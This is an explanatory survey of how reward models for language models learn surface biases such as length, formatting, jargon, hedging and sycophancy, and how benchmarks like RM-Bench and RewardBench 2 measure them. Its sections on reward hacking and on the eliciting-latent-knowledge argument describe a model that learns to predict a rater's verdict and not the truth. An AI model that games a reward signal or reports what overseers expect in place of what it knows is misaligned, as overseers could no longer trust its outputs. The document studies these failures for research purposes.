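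Xie and colleagues found a related problem in the Bradley-Terry loss itself. The formula for the last layer shows that the training step on a pair grows with the distance between the two answers' representations. Standard training therefore learns least from the pairs that best isolate a substantive error. Two programs that are identical except for one fatal bug, for example, have very similar representations, so the pair produces a small step even when the model ranks it wrongly. A refusal paired with a detailed answer produces a large one. In their experiments, steps did grow with distance among pairs on which the model was equally wrong. On RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, the reasoning pairs were the closest together and produced the smallest steps. Rescaling the loss to offset distance raised accuracy on reasoning by more than 5 percent in some of their tests, which suggests that the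 small steps had been limiting the models' accuracy.

### What reward models pick up from their data

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for the features that reward models learn from particular datasets. They used two datasets of human preferences: PRISM, which has about 58,000 pairs of answers from 21 language models, and Community, which has about 137,000 pairs in which both answers come from the same model. For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets, so that each pair was included 20 times and left out 5 times. They then compared the average probability the reward model gave to the right answer when the pair was included and when it was left out. A large difference means the model had to memorise the pair, because nothing it learned from the other pairs led to the right answer.

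In PRISM, the strongest predictor of how the reward models performed was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of models that people tended to like, and they memorised the cases in which a usually popular model lost. Relying on style this way works while the language models keep their quality, but it helps little when every answer comes from the same policy, as in most reinforcement learning.

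In Community, the reward models couldn't use the writer as a clue, but they may have used when the data were collected. They did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. The dataset's creators had recruited nearly all of these people in a second wave. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, and concluded that the models had memorised an artefact of data collection. Another possibility is that these users wanted different answers, in which case the models had too few examples of a real preference.

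As the one-feature illustration suggests, the reward models generalised easily to pairs in which the longer or more complex answer won, and had to memorise many of those in which it lost. The pairs they memorised most in PRISM included some whose preferred answer was a single word. Compliance followed the same pattern, with refusals as the exceptions. A reward model can therefore reach high accuracy on its training data while relying on a crude rule, because it memorises the exceptions and applies the rule to new pairs.

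Verhoeven and colleagues describe these results as associations, not causal effects. Leaving each pair out only five times also makes the estimates noisy. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared the training data with the finished models' choices. They studied length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) in four reward models trained on the same dataset. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used a list, the labels favoured that answer 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. The researchers then had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Averaged across the five features, a feature's presence correlated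 at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices on the same pairs.

The link between the training data and the reward models' choices is less consistent than those averages suggest. Lists had the larger skew in the data, yet the models agreed with people most closely on lists, because people liked lists too. Jargon had only a slight skew, but the models disagreed with the human majority on it more than half the time.

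Part of the explanation may lie in how the study counts choices. A reward model that learned the 54.4 percent figure perfectly, and nothing else about jargon, would score an answer with jargon just 0.18 points higher. But if two answers differ only in jargon, that small lead decides the comparison every time. A slight preference in the labels can therefore become a near-certain choice between otherwise equal answers without any mistake in training. An optimiser that picks the highest score will follow that preference equally reliably.

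### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether skewed data cause skewed scores, because they changed the data. They started with a public preference dataset and removed every pair in which either answer contained one of the formats under study, which left about 71,600 pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which only the preferred answer had bold text or a list. After training a reward model on each mixture, they measured how often it chose a formatted answer over an unformatted one.

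| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Bold answer wins | List answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |

About a hundred pairs were enough to raise the win rate for lists by 20 points. The formula for a training step helps explain this, because every added pair pushed the weight in the same direction and the cleaned dataset contained no formatted answers that could push it back. Ordinary data would contain some lists that lost, so biasing it would probably take more than 0.14 percent. Still, after developers remove nearly every example of a format, the few that remain can determine how the model scores it.

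In the first row, the reward model chose bold answers 57.5 percent of the time, although its training data contained no bold text. With about 200 test answers per format, that is roughly two standard errors above an even split, so chance could explain it. If the preference is real, it must have come from the underlying language model or from features that resemble bold text.

### What the base model brings

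Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that the language model a reward model is built on affects its scores. They had reward models score every possible one-token answer (a token is a word or piece of a word) to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

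The difference also appeared in a wider test of ten leading reward models on 27 positively worded prompts. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, while those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. On 27 negative prompts, such as one asking for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed, as we would expect if the models differed consistently in their values. The same split appeared in the probabilities that the original language models gave to those words before any preference training.

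Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In another series of runs, it took around 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap. Reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both others after 100,000 pairs.

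The same mechanism should apply to surface features and to tasks like judging a proof. This example is different in both respects, since it involves one-word answers about the greatest thing in the world, and a leaning towards "Freedom" is a value. But preference training always starts from a network that already has associations, and it corrects them only where the comparisons contradict them. If a developer finds a bias that the labels can't explain, trying another base model is a better first step than collecting more labels.

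### Why more of the same data may not help

More data reduces random error. In the one-feature illustration, a thousand pairs would give a rough estimate of how quality varies with the feature and a million would give a very precise one, but the model would still rank 70.5 percent of pairs correctly.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe two ways that reliance on surface features persists even with unlimited data. In the first, winning answers have more of the spurious feature on average, as with length on Chatbot Arena. In the second, which they call leakage, the feature correlates with a real merit, and training credits the feature for it. For example, thorough answers tend to be both more accurate and longer. The data source produces both patterns, so more samples from it reproduce them. Their theory covers a simplified type of policy trained directly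 on preference pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss, but the same reasoning applies to a reward model with a linear last layer.

A deeper problem is that many different reward functions can fit the same comparisons. Imagine a training set in which every winner is long and correct and every loser is short and wrong. Consider three ways of scoring:

| Scoring rule | Long and correct | Short and wrong | Short and correct | Long and wrong |
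|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point for being correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One point for being long | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half a point for each | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rules give the winner a lead of exactly 1 point on every training pair, so they have the same loss however many pairs there are. The data therefore cannot determine which rule is right, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. The rules differ only on kinds of pair that the dataset does not contain, and they differ most when a short correct answer is compared with a long wrong one. Which rule the model ends up with depends on its starting point and on what it learns most easily, and both seem to favour length.

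Real datasets are less extreme and include pairs in which a short correct answer competes with a long wrong one. But these pairs help only if raters label them correctly. If a rater prefers the long, confident and wrong explanation of the seasons to the short correct one, the pair becomes evidence for the length rule. Such mistakes are common, since raters rely on length and assertiveness when they can't check an answer. Collecting more labels from the same raters adds more misleading pairs along with the useful ones.

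### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

Even if the developers avoid that problem by using only cases in which the raters are always right, one ambiguity remains, and it has become a well-known problem in AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents it through the story of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A clever enough sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict this, the system must in some sense have worked out that the diamond will be gone. The developers want to train a "reporter" that reports this knowledge when asked whether the diamond is still there.

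They train the reporter on simple situations, in which people watching the video can tell what happened. Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly:

- A "direct translator" answers from what the system itself has worked out about the diamond.
- A "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video.

The human simulator and the translator give the same answers whenever people are right, so they have the same loss on training data without human mistakes. They disagree when the camera footage is misleading, which is when the developers most need the truth. If people make a mistake in the training data, the human simulator reproduces it and gets a lower loss than the translator.

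A reward model could score an answer by whether the network's own knowledge supports it, which corresponds to the translator, or by how a rater would judge it, which corresponds to the simulator. Training on easy cases is risky because both functions can fit the correct labels, so we can't tell from the labels which one the model has learned.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, a model learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict are both optimal in training. The two predictions differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

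The first theorem assumes that the judge makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern. Any system that performs optimally under every change of circumstances must then simulate the judge. The second theorem assumes that the judge is perfect in training but makes mistakes elsewhere. If the training method does not favour one optimal system over another, it may produce one that simulates the judge.

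"Impossibility" here means that training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. It doesn't mean that honest systems are impossible or even unlikely.

### Replies to the argument

The most promising reply is that real training favors some solutions over others. It starts from a pretrained language model, and putting weight on a feature the network already has is easier than building a new one. If the network already represents whether a statement is true, a modest number of correct labels could connect that feature to the score. Christiano and colleagues themselves considered it plausible that direct translation would be the most natural way to answer.

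There is some evidence for such features. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched inside language models, without using labels, for a signal that took opposite values for a statement and its negation. Answering yes-or-no questions from this signal was somewhat more accurate than asking the models directly. The success of easy training data in the experiments by Hase and colleagues also suggests that such features exist.

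But a truth-related feature is only one of several features from pretraining that the reward model could use. Others include popular opinion and the length of the answer. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that probes meant to detect truth failed to generalise in basic ways, so they may detect something that merely accompanies truth. Language models also learn from a great deal of text by people who are mistaken, and presumably represent what people tend to believe as well as what is true.

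A second reply is that the labels' mistakes favour the simulator only if they are predictable. If raters erred at random, their mistakes could not be predicted from the answer, and the best way to predict their labels would be to predict the truth. But the errors in the studies so far do have a pattern. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, a simple rule based on two easy tests predicted the raters' verdicts better than actual correctness did.

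Others have hoped that a penalty on complexity would favour the translator, because simulating a human judge would be too complicated to be worth learning. This argument is somewhat plausible for a full simulation of an expert's reasoning, but much weaker for a reward model, which can roughly imitate a hurried rater using only length, confidence and formatting. *ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues wrote their report, discusses another proposal that also has a weakness. It would reward reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state, but a human simulator could satisfy it by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities that a person would consider consistent with the video.

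The theorems cover only training that depends on a system's behaviour, so evidence from inside the network could help distinguish a score based on truth from one that imitates the rater. Friedl and colleagues suggest using this evidence as feedback. Developers can also add labels for cases in which a typical rater would be wrong and a slower, more expert check has found the right answer. On these cases, a score based on truth has a lower loss than one that imitates the typical rater. The labels can't rule out a score that imitates the expert, but the expert makes fewer mistakes. A few hundred such labels may help more than many thousands of ordinary ones, provided the expert checks cover the kinds of error that the policy is likely to produce.

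## Testing accuracy when style and substance disagree

The standard test of a reward model measures accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score:

accuracy = (number of pairs with r(better) > r(worse)) / (number of pairs)

Random guessing between two answers is right 50 percent of the time, but a scorer that uses only surface features can do much better. If the better answer is longer in 80 percent of the pairs, a program that always picks the longer answer will score 80 percent.

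Test makers can create such patterns without meaning to. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, point out that an easy way to build a test is to have a strong language model write the better answers and a weak one the worse answers. A reward model can then do well by recognising the strong model's style. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes another such pattern in the first RewardBench, where the right solutions to mathematics problems often put the final result in a box, while the wrong ones put it after the heading "# Answer".

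According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the 2024 reward model Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 ranked 94.3 percent of pairs correctly on RewardBench, but 42.1 percent correctly on pairs in which the wrong answer had the more attractive style.

### One error in three styles

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench, a test of reward models, to separate style from substance. One of their examples has three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. The first correctly says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, and a reward model gave it 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but only lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, above the correct version's.

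RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on general chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. For mathematics and code, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote several solutions to each problem, and the researchers used known answers and automatic tests to pick a correct one and an incorrect one. For chat, they prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into correct answers, and people checked the results.

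GPT-4o's usual answers are detailed and use Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. The researchers had it remove the formatting to make a plain version, then summarise that to make a concise one. Three versions of the right answer and three of the wrong one give nine pairings:

| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
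| Right answer concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Right answer detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Right answer detailed and formatted | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The right answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs, and the wrong answer does in hard pairs. In normal pairs, the two answers match only roughly in style. The detailed right answers in chat average 351 tokens and the detailed wrong ones 406, so a reward model that prefers longer answers loses some accuracy on normal chat pairs too.

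### Reading the gap between the splits

A scorer that looked only at style would get 100 percent on easy pairs, 50 on normal pairs and 0 on hard ones. A scorer that ignored style would get about the same on all three. Most reward models fall in between, and a simple calculation gives a rough idea of where. Suppose the right answer leads by *a* because of its substance, with random variation of standard deviation 1, and that the more elaborate style adds *b*. Then

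easy = Φ(a + b), normal = Φ(a), hard = Φ(a − b)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The normal score gives *a*. Converting the easy and hard scores back through Φ and halving the difference gives *b*.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Substance (*a*) | Style (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
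| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 | 0.46 | −0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 | 72.2 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| InternLM2-20B | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 1.64 | 0.39 |
| The same, with more training data | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 1.87 | 0.23 |

The first row shows the top-ranked model of the nearly 40 reward models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2024. Style and substance had almost equal influence on its scores, so it did slightly worse than chance on hard pairs, where the two conflict. Its accuracy on these pairs was only 28.4 percent in mathematics and 30.7 percent in code, which means it usually preferred the well-presented mistake. Of the 20 best models by overall average, 13 scored below 50 percent on hard pairs.

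SOLAR had the highest hard score of those 20, but it did worse on easy pairs than on hard ones. It seems to have had a mild preference for plain, short answers, which helps when the wrong answer is the elaborate one. A high hard score is therefore good evidence of judgement only if the easy and normal scores are also high.

### Scores since 2024

The Nemotron and InternLM2 models have nearly the same average score, but their hard scores differ by 15 points, so readers comparing reward models need to know which score a paper reports.

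Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, report an overall average of 87.1 percent on RM-Bench for a reward model trained to give the same reasons as human experts. They break this down by subject (74.9 for chat and 95.5 for mathematics, for example) but not by difficulty. The average weights the easy, normal and hard splits equally, so the hard score could be as low as 61.3 percent if the other two were perfect.

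*Skywork-Reward-V2* has the best hard scores in the table, 86.5 and 93.5. Better data probably explains most of the improvement, since an earlier Skywork model, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 49.3. The developers trained the new series on 26 million preference pairs, which they selected and relabelled using human judgements and language models. In their tests, human labels raised the average score across benchmarks by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, and by 3.2 points when annotators also had guidelines, search engines and strong language models to help them.

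RM-Bench takes its prompts from public datasets, so a reward model may have been trained on some of them. The Skywork developers removed every training example that shared a 13-word sequence with a benchmark prompt and then ran stricter checks. Such filters can miss paraphrases, and they don't stop a reward model from learning patterns typical of GPT-4o's writing from other data.

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a reward model that still had this problem, despite the strong results others achieved in 2025. The model was built on Gemma 2 9B and trained on an older Skywork dataset. It scored 87.6, 70.6 and 42.4 on the three splits, much like the models of 2024. A method for reducing bias changed the scores to 82.0, 71.2 and 52.6. By the calculation above, the influence of style fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while the influence of substance hardly changed (0.54 to 0.56). The hard score therefore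 rose by ten points even though the model was barely better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Results from different papers are hard to compare. Liu and colleagues report a hard score of 50.7 for InternLM2-20B, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 62.8 for the same model. Developers choosing between two reward models should run both through the same test themselves.

### What RewardBench 2 corrected

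Most early tests reused prompts from benchmarks that developers also use to evaluate the finished policy, so a reward model could look useful because both tests contained the same questions. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) addressed this by taking about 70 percent of their 1,865 prompts from previously unreleased questions by real chatbot users and checking all the prompts for overlap with 20 common benchmarks.

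In most of the test, the reward model has to pick the one right answer from four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 percent. Another subset, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one. The gap between the two groups should also be larger than the spread among the right answers, which ordinary accuracy doesn't measure.

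Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Some of the drop comes from the new format, in which a model must rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks 90 percent of single pairs correctly would do this only 73 percent of the time (0.9³) if the three comparisons were independent. They are not quite independent, because they share the same right answer, so the real figure would be somewhat higher.

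RewardBench 2 does not replace a test of style, because reward models with similar scores on it can differ widely on such a test. *Open Rubric System* (2026) lists two reward models that score 75.3 and 78.2 on RewardBench 2, but their hard scores on RM-Bench are 42.1 and 70.1.

### Surface cues in the new test

Answers to new prompts can still contain cues that give away their labels, as *UNMASK* reports for RewardBench 2. To find these cues, the researchers had a language model propose patterns as short programs, such as a check for more than three bullet points. They kept a pattern only if it predicted the labels in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.

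Only one in four answers is right, so answers with a feature unrelated to correctness would be right about 25 percent of the time. In the mathematics subset, answers containing "let me help you solve this step by step" were right 86 percent of the time, presumably because the phrase is a habit of a language model that happens to be good at mathematics. In the factuality subset, answers with section headings were right 47 percent of the time.

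In the safety subset, answers with apologetic language were right 89 percent of the time. This is almost inevitable because each item has one answer that declines the request, which is always the right one, and three that comply. A scorer that only detected refusals could get close to full marks. RM-Bench guards against this better because 157 of its 441 safety prompts only sound dangerous, and refusing them is wrong. Always preferring the refusal would therefore score 64 percent.

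In the subset that tests whether answers stay on topic, long answers and answers with bullet points were more likely to be wrong, so a reward model with the usual bias towards length would score lower.

*UNMASK* did not run any reward models on RewardBench 2, so it shows which shortcuts are available, not whether models use them. A model may make little use of an available shortcut. In *UNMASK*'s tests on film reviews, 13 word patterns predicted whether a review was positive, but editing them out did not significantly change a classifier's output.

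### Every test needs a surface-only baseline

Evaluators should run a scorer that uses only surface features on the same test and report its accuracy beside the reward model's. A simple classifier is enough, and its inputs might be length, counts of lists and headings, bold text, stated confidence, and stock phrases such as apologies. Fitting it on half of the test items and scoring it on the other half shows which cues the test contains. If it is fitted on the reward model's training data instead, its accuracy shows how far shortcuts from that data would carry over to the test.

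Beating the baseline overall is not sufficient, as an invented example shows. A baseline gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right, and two reward models each get 760 right:

| | On the 700 pairs the baseline gets right | On the 300 it gets wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 650 (93%) | 110 (37%) | 76% |
| Reward model B | 546 (78%) | 214 (71%) | 76% |

Model A mostly follows the surface features and does worse than chance on pairs where those features favor the worse response. Model B is nearly as accurate on those pairs as on the others. Developers who saw only the overall accuracy of 76 percent would have no reason to choose B.

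A baseline can detect only the cues its makers thought to include. A baseline that leaves out refusals, for example, will make the safety subset look much harder to game than it is. A low baseline score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

### Does higher accuracy produce a better policy?

Developers use reward models to produce better policies, so a benchmark is useful to them if it predicts how good the resulting policy will be. RewardBench 2 predicts this well for best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 answers to each question in seven standard evaluations, then used each of 113 reward models to select the highest-scoring answer. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they selected. This makes sense, since picking one answer from 16 closely resembles the benchmark's task of picking one from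 four.

The link between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models using PPO, a common algorithm. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies. Some of the highest-scoring ones barely improved the policy because they came from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different prompts. The researchers conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. They advise developers to apply a leading reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

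Liu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the results of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.21 for the first RewardBench. This is encouraging, but the comparison uses only four reward models, and a correlation of 0.55 could be chance (p = 0.07). Liu and colleagues also used hard scores for mathematics and safety but normal scores for code, which they say varies less in style. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, found rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. Two rival benchmarks had correlations of 0.14 or below. These are values that ranking just six models would produce, so they are very imprecise.

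### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical explanation for part of this weak link. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. If the scores barely vary across the answers that the policy is likely to write, meaning that the reward variance is tiny, the policy gets almost no signal about which answers to make more probable.

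Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, with true values of 1, 2 and 3:

| | Scores for the three answers | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance | Initial rate of improvement in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 3 of 3 | 0.00007 | 0.002 |
| Reward model B | 0.00, 1.00, 0.90 | 2 of 3 | 0.20 | 0.100 |

The last column comes from applying the standard policy-gradient formula to a policy with one adjustable number per answer. The less accurate model B improves the policy 45 times as fast as A at first, because it clearly separates the worst answer from the other two. With enough training, though, the policy would settle on the second-best answer under B and the best answer under A.

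Multiplying A's scores by 50 would solve the problem in this example. Razin and colleagues put the reward models in their experiments on a common scale, so differences in variance reflected how well each model separated the policy's answers.

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is nearly always wrong. The second proof assumes a simplified policy like the one in the example, and both assume exact gradients. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and in some cases training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward.

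The variance of a reward model's scores also depends on the policy. A reward model may separate one policy's answers clearly and give nearly identical scores to another's, so no benchmark that tests the reward model alone can identify the best one for every policy. Before a long training run, developers can sample answers from their own policy and measure the variance of their scores. They should also have experts label some of those answers, because accuracy on other models' writing may not carry over.

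### How much an accuracy score can establish

A bad result is easier to interpret than a good one. A reward model that scores 30 percent on hard mathematics pairs is unsafe for choosing between mathematical answers that differ in style, whatever its average score. A high score on RM-Bench's hard pairs is good evidence that length and Markdown don't dominate the model's scores, but weak evidence about features the test doesn't vary, such as confidence or jargon. Small differences in accuracy may also be noise, because RM-Bench has only 129 chat prompts. If results on the same prompt are highly correlated, a chat score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 4 points.

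A model can make the correct choice for a poor reason. Wang and colleagues describe two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, that both picked the better of two sets of advertisements with a 100-character limit. o3 checked the lengths, while o3-mini relied partly on a heading that labeled the advertisements as short enough.

The most serious limitation is that developers need to know which answer in a test pair is better, and they can't yet know this for new drug forecasts or research ideas. They can test the reward model on old cases with known outcomes and compare it with a baseline that uses only surface features, but they then have to assume that the reward model judges new cases the same way.

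## Finding which features move the score

Two reward models with the same accuracy can rely on different features. Controlled pairs, in which only one feature changes, show which features move the score.

### Why a correlation is not enough

The quickest measurement uses answers as they come:

naive estimate = average score of answers with the feature − average score of answers without it

The correlation between a feature and the score can be large even when the reward model ignores the feature. If a reward model counts only correct facts, and the longer answers in a collection happen to contain more of them, scores will rise with length even though padding an answer would not raise its score. A correlation can also be missing when the reward model does use the feature. If the longer answers contain more mistakes, the scores of a reward model that rewards length and penalizes mistakes may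 show no correlation with length.

The result also depends on how the tester groups the answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score 64 answers to each of 512 prompts. The absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.32 across all answers, but only 0.10 among answers to the same prompt. Much of the larger figure probably came from differences between prompts, since some prompts get both long answers and high scores. Those differences don't matter when a reward model chooses among answers to one prompt.

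Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define the quantity that testers actually want as a causal effect:

effect = average of [R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

Here R is the score, x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₀ are two versions of an answer that differ only in that y₁ has the feature. A collection of answers normally contains only one version of each, so the tester has to produce the other.

### Building controlled pairs

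The test has four steps:

1. Choose a feature that an editor could add or remove, such as an opening apology. "Helpfulness" is too vague, because different editors would make different changes.
2. Take a sample of answers, preferably from the policy that the reward model will score, and have a person or a language model add or remove the feature while changing as little else as possible.
3. Check that the edit changed the feature and nothing else, above all not the correctness of the answer.
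4. Score both versions and average the differences over many prompts.

The third step is the hardest. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used two language models to grade edits from 1 to 10. When the editing model was only told to remove a feature, its edits averaged 7.97 from one grader and 8.43 from the other. When it also received the passages that showed the feature, the averages rose to 9.32 and 9.19.

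One of their examples shows how a clean-looking edit can still change an answer's substance. The prompt is a question about why cattle can fly. The original answer says, confusingly, that cattle "have wings or the ability to fly" but are not naturally capable of flight. To test whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that get to the point, the editing model put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the front, and the score rose from 0.30 to 3.03. But the new sentence also clears up a muddled answer, so some of the rise may be a reward for accuracy. The reverse edit was a cleaner test because it started with an already correct answer and moved its conclusion to the end, which lowered the score from 7.06 to 5.75. That suggests directness adds about 1.3 points here, less than half of what the first edit implied.

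### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to change one feature of a text often changes other things too. Reber and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever feature they had told it to change. The difference in score between an original and its rewrite then reflects both the intended change and the corrected typos.

Their solution, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), is to rewrite the answer a second time, back to its original state, and compare the two rewrites. Both have now had the same tidying, so its effect should cancel. Write Re(y, 1) for answer y rewritten to have the feature and Re(y, 0) for y rewritten to lack it. Leaving out the prompt, the difference for each answer is

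- if y has the feature: δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- if y lacks it: δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The estimate is the average of δ over all the answers.

To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed a feature with a known effect. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to its score, and planted typos only in the reviews that do. These are the scores for two of the reviews:

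| Review | Original | Rewritten once | Rewritten twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 (consonant) | −5.6 (vowel) |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 (vowel) | −5.1 (consonant) |

Three ways of estimating the effect of a vowel give three different answers:

- The naive estimate compares the originals: −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4.
- Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 for the first review and −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 for the second, an average of −1.0.
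- RATE gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 for the first and −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 for the second, an average of −0.05.

In the full experiment, the first two estimates also moved further from zero as the researchers planted more typos, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is unbiased under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the score independently of the feature. Typo correction plausibly meets the first assumption, but changes in length often won't, because a model tends to add facts when it lengthens an answer and cut them when it shortens one. RATE would then count the value of those facts as an effect of length. A tester can reduce the problem by telling the rewriter to restate what is already there, but should still read a sample of the rewrites.

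The effect of adding a feature can also differ from the effect of removing it, and Reber and colleagues recommend deciding which effect matters. For a developer worried about reward hacking, it is usually the effect of adding, since a policy in training will add whatever raises the reward model's score.

On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. The developers of one of these models had tried to remove biases, including length bias, from another. By RATE's estimates, they achieved less than the naive estimates suggested and may have introduced a penalty on complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mostly an artefact of naive evaluation. That may be right for the models they tested, but directly editing length has had large effects on other models' scores.

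### Length and hedging in five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested a 2023 reward model built on a small network called DeBERTa, and four newer ones that score well on benchmarks. To test the effect of length, they used primary-school arithmetic problems, where a solution can get longer without becoming more or less correct. A language model solved each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. If length didn't affect the score, the padded solutions would outscore the incorrect ones as often as the originals did.

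The table gives those two rates as percentages. It also shows how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model lost when the correct answer included a hedge, and how often the model favored a wrong answer that the user had suggested.

| Reward model | Correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Points lost to a hedge | Sides with a wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |
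| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |

The DeBERTa model could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, and padding raised its apparent accuracy by 34 points. The newer models instead penalized padding. Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected when they tried to remove the preference for long answers. A fairly small language model wrote the padding, and any mistakes or clutter it introduced would explain part of the penalty. A mild penalty for padding is also reasonable, since most readers dislike it, but it shouldn't be large enough to make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

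The AllenAI model shows how a correlation can mislead. Its scores had a 0.37 correlation with length on RewardBench 2, yet padding correct arithmetic solutions lowered its accuracy by 25 points. The two tests used different prompts, so the results don't contradict each other. But a developer who saw only the correlation might add a length penalty, which would make the arithmetic problem worse.

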